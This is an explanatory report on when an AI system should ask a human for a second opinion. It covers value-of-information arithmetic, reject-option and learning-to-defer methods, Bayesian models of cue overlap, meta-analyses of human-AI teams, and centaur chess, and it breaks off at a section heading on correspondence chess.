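# When an AI system should ask for a human second opinion

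## When asking a human is worth the cost

Many AI systems can either decide a case themselves or ask a person first. A program that reads mammograms can pass a scan to a radiologist, and a coding agent, which writes and runs software for a user, can stop and wait for permission. In this report, a second opinion is a human judgment on a case that the system seeks before anyone acts on its own answer. Getting one takes time and money, and a wrong answer from the human can make the decision worse. Whether to ask is therefore a decision problem too, and decision theorists had worked out most of the mathematics by 1970.

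Whether a machine should ask for a human opinion depends on how good the machine is, and one view holds that a good enough machine should mostly stop asking. A commenter on the shortform page of AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (a running thread of brief notes on an online forum) argues for this view with the example of a machine that shadows a physician. From each patient's data, the machine learns to predict what a good physician would decide and how the patient would then fare. Once the real physician has decided, it predicts the outcome of that decision too. After many patients, it can identify cases where the physician's choice looks substantially worse than the good physician's, and it calls for a second opinion when it is highly confident of this.

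The commenter argues that the machine's own prediction will eventually be worth more than anything another human could add. The best course would then be to fire the physician and let the machine decide, trusting it to ask for a second opinion when it is not confident. The commenter's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, which would probably gain nothing by consulting another master about a bad move.

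Under the shadowing scheme, the machine observes only the outcomes of the treatments patients received, so it must estimate what other treatments would have done. The larger claim, about the crossover, is also qualified, because the machine still asks a human when it is unsure, even after the physician has gone. This matters little if unsure cases are rare and low-stakes, but if they are common or dangerous, a human is still needed for most of what the physician did.

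### The price of an answer

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For a second opinion, it equals the expected loss without the human's answer minus the expected loss with it. An AI system should ask when this value exceeds the combined value of everything that asking uses up, including money, time and the human's attention, with both measured in the same unit.

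Ronald Howard, who gave decision analysis much of its vocabulary in the 1960s, asked how much a decision-maker should pay an imaginary clairvoyant to reveal an unknown fact. The clairvoyant removes all the uncertainty, so the loss falls to zero. The lecture notes *The value of information* state that perfect information is therefore worth exactly the expected loss of the best action available without it. This is the most any adviser can be worth, and a system can compute it before it knows anything about the adviser.

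*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes three ways to measure this value: the expected monetary gain, which suits a risk-neutral decision-maker; the expected increase in utility; and Howard's buying price, the most one should pay for the answer. The examples below assume risk neutrality, so expected losses can be added together.

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied this weighing of benefit against disruption to everyday software. Its test case was LookOut, an assistant for scheduling meetings. Because the stakes were small, LookOut had little room for needless questions. An interruption can easily bother the user more than the help benefits them.

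### An adviser who is right 85% of the time

A system can use a human's answer in two ways. In deferral, the system hands the case to the human, whose answer replaces its own. In combination, it merges the human's answer with its own prediction, giving each appropriate weight. An example with invented figures shows the difference.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and either mistake would be equally bad. The machine is 70% sure of A. The human is right 85% of the time whichever answer is true, and the human's errors are independent of the machine's. If the machine asks, there is a 64% chance the human will say A, which should raise the machine's confidence in A to 93%. There is a 36% chance the human will say B, which should lower its confidence in A to 29% and make it switch to B. Asking therefore raises the machine's expected accuracy from 70% to 85%.

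Now suppose the machine assigns A a 95% probability. The human will say B with probability 18.5%, but even then A remains more likely, at 77%. The machine gives the same answer whatever the human says, so asking has no benefit. Deferring to the human would lower the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 85%.

When a question has two possible answers and both errors are equally bad, the value of asking depends on the machine's confidence, p, and the human's accuracy, h. Asking is worth h − p when p is below h, and nothing otherwise. If the human is 85% accurate and a consultation must add more than 5 points of accuracy to be worthwhile, asking makes sense only when the machine's confidence is below 80%.

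This arithmetic also explains why the machine in the forum comment calls for help when it is confident. It is reviewing a physician's decision, and that decision is also evidence. Suppose the machine is 90% sure of A, and a physician who is right 85% of the time picks B. The machine's confidence in A should fall to 61%. A second physician, independent of the first, would then raise expected accuracy by 24 points, although before the disagreement a single opinion would not have raised it at all.

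When one physician disagrees with the machine, it has reason to consult another unless it started at about 97%. So a machine that is merely better than the average physician has not yet reached the commenter's crossover in cases where a physician objects. The 97% figure assumes that the two physicians err independently. Doctors with similar training share some mistakes, and the more their information overlaps, the less the second one adds.

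### Why a free answer cannot hurt, and when it can

Behind the example lies a theorem. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it whenever there is some chance that the information will change the decision. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof in a few lines. Write g(k, j) for what act j contributes to expected utility in the event that the inquiry has result k. Someone who decides at once must choose one act for all results and gets

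maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

Someone who waits can choose the best act for each result and gets

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j).

The sum for the person who waits cannot be smaller, because that person can still choose the same act whatever the human says. In the 70% case, sticking with A yields 0.595 when the human says A and 0.105 when the human says B, for a total of 0.70. Switching to B when the human says B replaces the 0.105 with 0.255 and raises the total to 0.85. In the 95% case, A is the better act whichever answer the human gives, so the two sums are equal.

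Skyrms traced the idea back further, to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Ramsey's version suits second opinions because the decision-maker cares whether one proposition is true but learns about another, which matters only because it shifts the probability of the first. A radiologist's "yes", for example, makes cancer more likely but not certain. Ramsey also let the act vary continuously, as the dose of a drug does, so any relevant evidence changes the best act a little and has some value. The example has a dead zone above 85% because the machine could give only two answers. A system that sets doses has more to gain from a weak opinion than one that only says yes or no.

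The human's answer doesn't have to be a crisp statement either. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds even if nobody can describe what the decision-maker will learn, as long as the decision-maker regards the expected change in belief as genuine learning. In practice, that means today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities expected afterwards. The example meets this condition because 64% of 93% plus 36% of 29% comes to 70%.

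Skyrms states the assumptions behind the proof, and each can fail in a consultation. The inquiry must be free, and it must not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it. Similarly, a patient may deteriorate while the hospital looks for a specialist. The decision-maker must also update correctly on the answer and then choose the best act. A machine designed to defer to every human objection violates this last condition. In the 95% case, asking lowers its accuracy by 10 points, even though the question was free.

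### When one mistake is worse than another

In medicine, a missed disease and a false alarm are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a missed disease is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the human is still right 85% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. Treating is then the better choice when the probability of disease exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, because at that probability the expected harm from a miss equals the expected harm from a false alarm.

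Suppose the machine estimates a 3% probability of disease, and a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms. Without asking, the machine does not treat, and its expected loss is 3% of 20, or 0.60 false alarms. If it asks and the human says "disease", the probability rises to about 15%, well above the threshold for treatment, and the machine should treat. If the human says "healthy", the probability drops to about 0.5%. The expected loss after asking is about 0.24, so the opinion is worth about 0.36 of a false alarm, compared with 0.60 for an opinion that is always right.

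In a thousand such patients, 30 have the disease, and the machine alone misses all of them. With the human's help it catches about 25, but about 146 healthy people are also treated. Judged by accuracy alone, the human seems to make the results worse, because the share of correct decisions falls from 97% to 85%, yet the total loss falls by three fifths.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities, with losses in false alarms.

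| Machine's probability of disease | Best decision alone | Expected loss alone | Expected loss after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Do not treat | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1% | Do not treat | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 3% | Do not treat | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 5% | Treat | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 8% | Treat | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 20% | Treat | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 30% | Treat | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

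Asking has value only when the probability of disease is between about 0.9% and 22%, and the value peaks at the treatment threshold, where the decision flips. A machine told to ask when "unsure", meaning near 50%, would ask about the wrong cases, because the value of asking depends on how close the case is to that threshold. At 50% it should simply treat, while at 3% it should ask, even though it is 97% sure that the patient is healthy.

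Results in decision analysis support the same conclusion, within limits. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* reports a 1982 proof by Mehrez and Stulman that perfect information is worth most when the decision-maker is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an option. Later work extended the proof to imperfect information. Both results apply only when the whole probability distribution shifts up or down without changing shape, and Bickel warns that fully general conclusions cannot be drawn.

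High stakes can therefore justify asking someone less accurate than the machine, but this depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a missed disease is as bad as 5 false alarms instead of 20, the treatment threshold rises to 1 in 6. A positive opinion raises the 3% patient's probability of disease only to 15%, which is below the threshold, so asking wouldn't change the treatment decision and is worth nothing. The machine cannot find this ratio in the patient's data, so somebody has to decide how many needless treatments are as bad as one missed disease.

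### The option to reject a case

Engineers came to the problem from pattern recognition, where a classifier sorts inputs such as handwritten characters into classes. A classifier with a reject option may decline to assign a case to any class. Another system or a human supervisor can then review the case, as the university slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option* describe. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described the best possible rule for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and t for a rejection, the classifier should reject a case whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds t.

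Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different settings of t. Lowering t slightly makes the classifier reject additional cases, each with an error chance of about t, so each rejection reduces the expected number of errors by about t. Adding up these reductions gives the error rate without anyone checking the answers, provided that the probabilities are right.

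Casati, Noël and Yang (2021), in *On the Value of ML Models*, update the rule for businesses that use a model when it is confident and otherwise fall back on a safe default, such as passing a chat to a human agent. Their version needs one number, the penalty ω, which is the amount by which a wrong answer is worse than handing over, divided by the amount by which a right answer is better than handing over. The model should act when its confidence exceeds ω/(ω + 1). With a penalty of 4 the threshold is 80%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. The formula also fits the human in the earlier example. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and a handover 0.85, the threshold is 85%.

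Both rules are for deferral, and they treat the human as a default with the same value in every case. They are easy to run because the system doesn't need to model what the human might say, but they leave out the gain from weighing the system's answer and the human's together.

### Confidence in the single case

All these rules compare a threshold with the machine's probability for one patient or one image, so they depend on that probability being calibrated. A calibrated machine is right in 95% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence. Suppose an overconfident machine is right in only 75% of those cases. The rules would not send them to the human, who is right 85% of the time, so accuracy on those cases would be 10 points lower than it could be. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff once the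 probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Calibration on average is too weak a requirement, however. Casati and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence never varies. A machine that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which cases to hand over. Suppose another machine is also right 80% of the time but reports 99% on half its cases and 61% on the other half, and its confidence matches its accuracy on each half. With the 85% human on call and equal costs, the first machine should ask about every case, which brings accuracy to 85%. The second should ask only about the half where it reports 61%, which brings accuracy to 92%.

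Casati and colleagues use "discrimination" to mean a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In their extreme example, a wrong answer loses 200 times what a right answer gains, and a model with 1% accuracy can be worth more than one with 99%. If the 99% model can't tell which of its answers are wrong, it loses more on the remaining 1% than it gains on the rest, so the best policy is never to use it. If the 1% model can identify exactly which of its answers are right, it has a small positive value. Such a model would be impractical, but the comparison shows why accuracy rankings are a poor guide to who should decide.

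A hospital with enough past cases can use them to test different confidence thresholds for asking a human and pick the best one. It then doesn't matter if the machine is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, as long as higher confidence still goes with better odds of being right. Rescaling the confidence scores can't improve on a threshold chosen this way, and it can't fix a machine that ranks its cases badly. That machine has to learn to tell its easy cases from its hard ones.

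The forum commenter partly recognized this, writing that the scheme fails unless the machine has a confidence estimate. The human's 85% accuracy is also an average, so it needs the same scrutiny. The cases where the machine is least confident may be blurred scans or rare diseases that doctors also find hard. If the human is right only 60% of the time on the half where the machine reports 61% confidence, the consultations add nothing, and the 92% in the comparison above falls back to about 80%.

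## How the value of a human opinion changes as the machine improves

As a machine improves, it makes fewer mistakes for a human to correct. It may also learn much of what the human knows, and then the human's answer adds less new information. Accuracy scores are a poor guide to how much the human can still add. Two doctors may each be right 85% of the time, but a machine that reads only scans can gain more from the one who examined the patient than from the one who looked at the same scans. Predicting when a machine should stop asking therefore requires knowing what information the human has that the machine lacks.

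### Cues that human and machine share

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this overlap. In the model, someone has to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how far a disease has advanced, and the loss is the squared error. There are many cues, each equal to the true value plus independent noise. The human averages one set of cues, the machine averages another, and some cues belong to both sets.

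The strength of an estimate is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The precisions of independent cues add up, so a party with twice as many cues has twice the precision. What everyone knows before seeing any cues also has a precision, called the prior precision. If the prior precision is 1 and the human's precision is 4, the human working alone has an expected squared error of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20.

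The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the machine's cues that the human also has. At 0, everything the machine knows is news to the human, and at 1 the machine only repeats what the human knew. Write τₕ for the human's precision and τₘ for the machine's. The part of the machine's answer that is new to the human then has precision

(1 − λ)² / (1/τₘ − λ²/τₕ).

A human who weighs the machine's answer correctly adds the precision of its new information to their own. If both parties have precision 4 and the overlap is 0.2, the new information has a precision of about 2.7, and the expected squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.13. Four fifths of the machine's cues are new to the human, and they would add 3.2 if the human could see them one by one. The gain is smaller because the machine reports only an average, and the human can't fully separate the new cues from the old ones in it.

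Amin and colleagues argue that λ depends more on the field than on the machine. If an improving machine keeps drawing cues at random from the same pool of records, it picks up cues familiar and unfamiliar to doctors in a fixed proportion. The proportion would change if new sensors were introduced or doctors started looking at different things. Random drawing is a strong assumption, because developers who train a machine to reproduce doctors' diagnoses probably give it the doctors' own cues first.

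### Counting the same evidence twice

By Good's theorem, free advice cannot hurt someone who weighs it correctly. Amin and colleagues also study people who weigh it incorrectly. In correlation neglect, a person treats advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a doctor sees a shadow on an X-ray and feels twice as sure it is a tumor after the machine flags one, even though the machine's output is based on the same shadow. Radiologists made this kind of error in an experiment that the section on diagnosis describes.

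For a human who double-counts in this way, the expected loss with the machine's advice is

1/T + 2λτₘ/T², where T = τ₀ + τₕ + τₘ

and τ₀ is the prior precision. The term 1/T would be the whole loss if the two sets of cues really were independent. The rest is a penalty that grows with the overlap.

Two thresholds follow from comparing this loss with the human's loss alone, 1/(τ₀ + τₕ), and the machine's loss alone, 1/(τ₀ + τₘ). The machine's advice improves the human's decisions once the machine's precision exceeds

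(τ₀ + τₕ)(2λ − 1).

This number is negative when the overlap is below one half, so any advice helps there, however weak the machine. The machine does better alone than the advised human once its precision exceeds

[τₕ − 2λτ₀ + √((τₕ − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτₕ(τ₀ + τₕ))] / 4λ.

Between the thresholds, human and machine together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. Complementarity disappears when the overlap exceeds a cutoff of ½ + τₕ/(2(τ₀ + τₕ)). Above that cutoff, the human should decide alone until the machine's precision passes the human's, and the machine should decide alone afterwards. The table applies these formulas to a human precision of 4 and a prior precision of 1, for which the cutoff is 0.9.

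| Overlap | Human alone is best | Human with the machine's advice is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | Machine precision below 12.9 | Above 12.9 |
| 0.7 | Below 2 | 2 to 4.8 | Above 4.8 |
| 0.95 | Below 4 | Never | Above 4 |

At an overlap of 0.7, advice from a machine of precision 1 raises the human's expected loss from 0.200 to 0.206, because most of the advice repeats information the human already has, and the human counts it again.

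Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if machines keep improving and people never learn to use them better. This conclusion depends on the double-counting. If people weighed the advice correctly, the machine alone would never beat the person and machine together in this model. So the threshold of 12.9 is the point where people's misuse of the advice does more harm than their knowledge does good, though they may still know things the machine does not.

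### What the human adds to the machine

When a machine seeks a second opinion, it already has its own estimate and the human's answer is the advice. The same formula gives the value of that answer if we swap the two parties. The relevant overlap is then the share of the human's cues that the machine also has, which rises as the machine improves even if λ stays constant.

If the human again has precision 4 and λ is 0.2, a machine of precision 4 shares a fifth of its cues with the human, which is also a fifth of the human's cues. At precision 10 the machine has half of the human's cues, and at precision 20 it has all of them.

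| Machine's precision | Share of the human's cues it has | Loss of the machine alone | Loss if the machine weighs the opinion correctly | Loss if a human decides and double-counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.2000 | 0.1304 | 0.1309 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.0909 | 0.0826 | 0.0844 |
| 15 | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.0614 | 0.0650 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.0476 | 0.0476 | 0.0528 |

The human's opinion cuts the expected squared error by about 0.070 at machine precision 4, by 0.008 at precision 10 and by nothing at precision 20. At precision 15, weighing the opinion correctly still cuts the error by about 0.001, but a human who double-counts makes the result worse than the machine's own. At that point, whether the opinion helps or hurts depends on who weighs it, although there is little left to gain.

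The machine should stop asking much earlier if consulting the human takes any time or effort. If that burden is equivalent to 0.02 of squared error, the machine should stop at a precision of about 7.4, when it has only 37% of the human's cues. The human still knows a good deal that the machine doesn't, but the machine's estimate is already so good that the extra knowledge would improve it too little to justify asking.

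The value reaches zero at precision 20 only because every human cue is available to the machine. Suppose instead that a quarter of the human's cues come from touching and talking to the patient and are not in any record. A machine of precision 20 that has the other three quarters would still gain about 0.0006 from the human's overall estimate. It would gain about 0.0022, more than three times as much, if the human reported only what the examination had added. A strong machine should therefore ask people what they noticed rather than what they concluded, because their conclusion mixes the new cues with cues the machine already has.

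A human opinion can also become more valuable as the machine improves, at least for a while. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

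If treatment makes sense only when a patient is more than 50% likely to be sick, the doctor's opinion is worthless without the machine, because it never changes who gets treated. With the machine, the doctor can confirm its result, and the two together can justify treatment. In 100,000 people, of whom 100 are sick, treating everyone whom both flag would reach 49 of the sick and about 10 healthy people. A nearly perfect machine would make the doctor's opinion worthless again.

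### Learning which cases to hand over

With squared error and cues of this kind, the human's answer has the same value in every case, so the machine should either always ask or never ask. In practice, machines are less accurate on some cases than others, and so are people. Chow's rule accounts only for the variation in the machine's accuracy, because its penalty for a rejection is fixed.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the loss the human would actually cause. They called the method learning to defer. With a consultation cost c, training minimizes the joint loss

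Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + sᵢ (ℓ(yᵢ, hᵢ) + c)].

In case i, yᵢ is the right answer, mᵢ is the machine's answer and hᵢ is the human's. The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is. The machine sets sᵢ to 1 to hand the case to the human and to 0 to answer it itself. Madras and colleagues proved that if the human's loss is the same in every case, minimizing this sum is equivalent to learning with a fixed rejection penalty.

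One example is a machine that detects melanoma but does badly on the rare kind that lacks pigment. If it deferred based only on its own confidence, it would pass these cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the machine should answer despite its low confidence. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased machine should pass on fewer of that group's cases.

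Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the optimal rule when all errors are equally bad. The machine should defer when the human's chance of being right on this case, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the machine's own chance. This is the rule from the earlier 85% example, with a separate accuracy for each kind of case. If the machine has a 70% chance of reading a scan correctly, the doctor reads that kind of scan correctly 72% of the time, and the penalty is 5 points, the machine should keep the scan, however accurate the doctor is on other kinds.

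To teach a machine this rule, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to its list of possible answers. In each example, training rewards the machine for putting probability on the right answer and, if the human was right, also for putting probability on "defer". They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the optimal rule. The method needs a record of people's answers in past cases, but no model of how they think. CoDoC, a deferral system for medical scans (see the section on breast screening), also learns from such records.

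A machine that will work with a human may need to be good at different cases from one that works alone. Mozannar and Sontag describe an example with two groups of cases, where a simple machine cannot handle both. If it is trained alone to fit both groups, it fits neither. If a human expert already handles the larger group perfectly, the machine should concentrate on the smaller group and defer to the expert on the larger one. The machine's accuracy across all cases may then be poor, even though it and the expert together make few mistakes.

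In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when the human chooses whether to accept the machine's answer or solve the case personally. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses b, and solving the case takes effort worth k. A human whose accuracy is a should accept the machine's answer whenever its confidence is at least a − k/(1 + b). If k is 0.5 and b is 1, even a human who is always right should accept any answer with at least 75% confidence.

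Under this rule, the machine's accuracy matters only in the cases where the human accepts its answer. Bansal and colleagues therefore retrained models to maximize the expected payoff of the human-machine pair. On hospital mortality records, a linear model lost 0.4 points of accuracy while the expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the actual payoff from the decisions fell from 0.80 to 0.765. The expected payoff calculation assumes that the model's stated confidence is accurate, so the experiment supports the argument in principle more than it supports the training method.

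### When handing over wastes the answer

All these deferral methods choose between two finished answers. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) shows with a small example how much this can waste. Each patient belongs to one of four equally likely classes, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which. The machine sees only one of these facts, from the vital signs, and the doctor knows only the other, from the patient's spoken history.

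The doctor and the machine each have one fact that rules out two of the four classes and leaves the other two equally likely, so each is right half the time. Accuracy therefore stays at 50% however the machine divides the cases between them. If the doctor instead gives the machine the fact from the patient's history, the machine can combine it with its own and identify the class every time. Measuring the doctor's value by deferral alone would miss this improvement.

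Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative "learning to ask". It uses a standard predictor, which works from the machine's own data, and an enriched predictor, which also uses what the human supplies, such as a diagnosis, a statement of confidence or the result of an extra test. For each case, the system estimates the value of information from past cases, as the amount by which the enriched predictor would reduce the expected loss. If the hospital can consult doctors on only 10% of cases, the best policy is to ask about the 10% with the largest expected reduction, leaving out any where it is zero.

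The human's answer may also contain a predictable error, which the machine can correct. If a forecaster's temperature guesses are always 3 degrees too high, subtracting 3 makes them accurate. On a yes-or-no question, an adviser who is wrong 85% of the time is as useful as one who is right 85% of the time, provided their error rates are known, because the machine can reverse the first adviser's answers. A machine that can only defer can't make these corrections, so it would be wrong 85% of the time when it deferred to the first adviser.

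*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns such corrections while deciding which answers to buy. In one example, the machine's own guess has an expected squared error of 0.09. The expert's answers are too high by an amount that depends on the circumstances. When they are 0.3 too high, their squared error is also 0.09, so they aren't worth paying for without correction. Correcting them reduces the error to zero, which makes them worth any fee below 0.09.

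The system's early corrections are bad, which makes a good expert seem not worth consulting. The system then stops asking and never collects the answers it needs to learn better corrections. Montreuil and colleagues give the system a bonus for consulting experts it is still uncertain about. They prove that, under their assumptions, the average loss per case from learning shrinks toward zero.

On four streams of test data, their system had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. On weather data from Jena, Germany, its cost was about 7% lower than that of the best alternative. When the fee rose fiftyfold, the system went from buying answers in 96% of cases to 0.1%, and it lost almost all of its advantage. The experts in these tests were simulated sensors and statistical models. Human errors may be less regular, and a correction helps only while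 the error it removes stays the same.

### Tests of people and machines together

Most experiments on human-machine teams leave the final decision to the human. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They expressed 370 results as Hedges' g, which measures a difference in performance in standard deviations. Teams did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the human or the machine alone, whichever was better.

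The average combines gains and losses. When the human was better alone, the team outperformed the human by 0.46, but when the machine was better alone, the team fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments in the collection used the same design on different tasks, with a machine that was 73% accurate on each. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine, which was worse than the machine alone. People who classified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

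These results are dated because few of the machines were generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of the human or the machine alone, by 0.35. The second estimate uses only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the machine alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.

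Newer machines have therefore not removed the problem on average. In the update, teams did better where human and machine handled different parts of a task, though the comparison can't establish that dividing the work was the cause. A machine that decides most cases and asks about a few divides the work in a similar way. But in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the human made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. The shortfall in those experiments is evidence about how well people use a machine's advice, so we can't infer from it how well a machine could use human advice.

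Some studies do find that people working with a machine outperform the machine alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a test in which people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the model could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. The result may not carry over to a machine that solves nearly all such questions on its own.

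Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds tentative evidence that people and AI worked better together when participants were told whether their answers were right. Explanations from the machine were associated with gains when participants got this feedback and with losses when they did not. None of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

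### Who is right when they disagree

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, October 2026) considers yes-or-no decisions in which the team keeps any answer the human and the machine share, so only their disagreements can change the result. The team is more accurate than the machine if the human is right in more than half of the disagreements where the team sides with the human. It is more accurate than the human if the machine is right in more than half of those where the team sides with the machine. When the machine is more accurate than the human overall, the first condition is enough for the team to beat both.

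Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions in seven clinical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw the machine's and then made a final decision. In three studies, the teams did better than either the doctors or the machine alone, and in all three the doctors were initially at least slightly more accurate than the machine. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the doctors, and the teams did worse than the machine alone. The 2024 meta-analysis had the same split.

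In the four failed studies, doctors corrected the machine readily enough but held on to too many of their own mistakes. Doctors who were right at first kept their answer against a wrong machine 85% to 91% of the time, while those who were wrong at first switched to the machine's right answer only 16% to 41% of the time. The paper's own counts therefore suggest a different explanation for the failures than its "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

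The counts also show how much an AI system could gain by asking. In a study of knee MRI scans, a simulated system was right 80% of the time and radiologists 76%. The system made 306 errors, and the radiologists' first answers were right in 223 of those cases. If it had deferred to them in only those 223 cases, its accuracy would have been 95%. But in another 284 cases only the system was right, so deferring in every case would have lowered its accuracy to 76%.

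*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) states that, in general, a system that defers some cases to a human beats the machine alone only if it picks more cases where only the human is right than cases where only the machine is right. In the MRI study, such a system would have had to do better than picking at random. The result depends on how often the human and the machine are wrong on the same cases, which can't be worked out from their separate accuracies. Both were wrong in 83 of the MRI cases, compared with about 73 if their errors had been independent.

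*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when the machine tends to err where the human does not, a decision-maker can find strategies that guarantee an improvement without knowing exactly how good each party's information is. The MRI errors coincided slightly more than chance would predict, so this guarantee would not have applied to them.

Even when a human-AI team does badly, the human may have information that the machine lacks. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from one party's judgments after seeing the other's. They used this measure to compare five AI models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, taking blood tests as the standard of truth. The reports added information to every model,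 and vice versa.

The same method shows how much information a team can lose. In a test of whether people could recognize deepfakes (videos that AI has altered or generated), the machine's predictions contained about 65% of the information that an ideal decision-maker could have used. Human judgments alone contained about 15%. When people saw the machine's predictions before giving their final answers, those answers contained only about 30%.

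Guo and colleagues also had 421 people estimate house prices with help from one of two machines. The machines were almost equally accurate, but only one used information that the participants could not interpret. That machine reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points and the other by 6.0, a difference too small to be conclusive. When the display also highlighted where the machine had something new to offer, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. The machine's estimate alone does little to help people distinguish new information from what they already know.

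A machine that needs an independent opinion also has to be careful about when it shows its own. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* points out that assistance can leave a person's overall accuracy unchanged while making the person less useful as a check. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, and a doctor who has not seen its answer is right 80% of the time, whether the machine is right or wrong. After seeing the machine's answers, the doctor might be right in 85% of cases where the machine is right and 35% where it is wrong. The doctor's overall accuracy is still 80%, but the doctor now catches 35% of the machine's errors instead of 80%.

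## Chess and Go: do superhuman programs gain from human advice?

Chess and Go are the best-known games in which machines seem to need no human advice. The forum commenter who expected good machines to stop asking was thinking of AlphaGo Zero. Chess has a longer record than Go because people and programs have played it as teams since 1998. Human partners made chess programs stronger for roughly a decade, but then their contribution shrank until it was hard to detect. In Go, researchers have since found a strategy that beat a superhuman program almost every time, although amateurs can defend against it.

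### Teams of people and programs

World chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. He then proposed advanced chess, in which each player consults an engine (a program that searches for good moves) but makes the final choice. Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first such match in León, Spain, in June 1998 and tied 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Six games are weak evidence, but Kasparov attributed the tie to the engines cancelling out his advantage in calculation.

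In eight online freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, people could enter alone, with an engine or as a larger team, and engines could enter by themselves. Players called a human-machine team a centaur. Two American amateurs using engines won the first tournament, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs, teams of humans and chess programs, consistently took first place in tournaments, even though chess programs were already superhuman. One of the eight victories is doubtful evidence that human advice helps, because the entry of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, won the second tournament, and a person may have added little to it.

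Centaur players said that much of their success came from knowing what their program was good and bad at. A study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, cited by Shoresh and Loewenstein, found no correspondence between players' results in ordinary tournaments and their results as centaurs, so being good at chess was apparently not what made someone a good partner for an engine.

In 1982, Kopec and Bratko tested people and programs on two kinds of chess problem. The programs were better at tactics, where a short forced sequence decides the game, and the people were better at positional problems, especially those about pawn structure. As engines improved at positional play, a human partner had fewer mistakes to correct.

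By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others saw little advantage left for centaurs, teams of a human and a chess engine. Kasparov still disagreed in 2017, saying that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best machines. At a freestyle tournament that year, an engine won and the best centaur came third. Engines have improved since. The developers of Stockfish, a leading free engine, say its 2026 version is stronger than any human even on old hardware.

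### The record from correspondence chess

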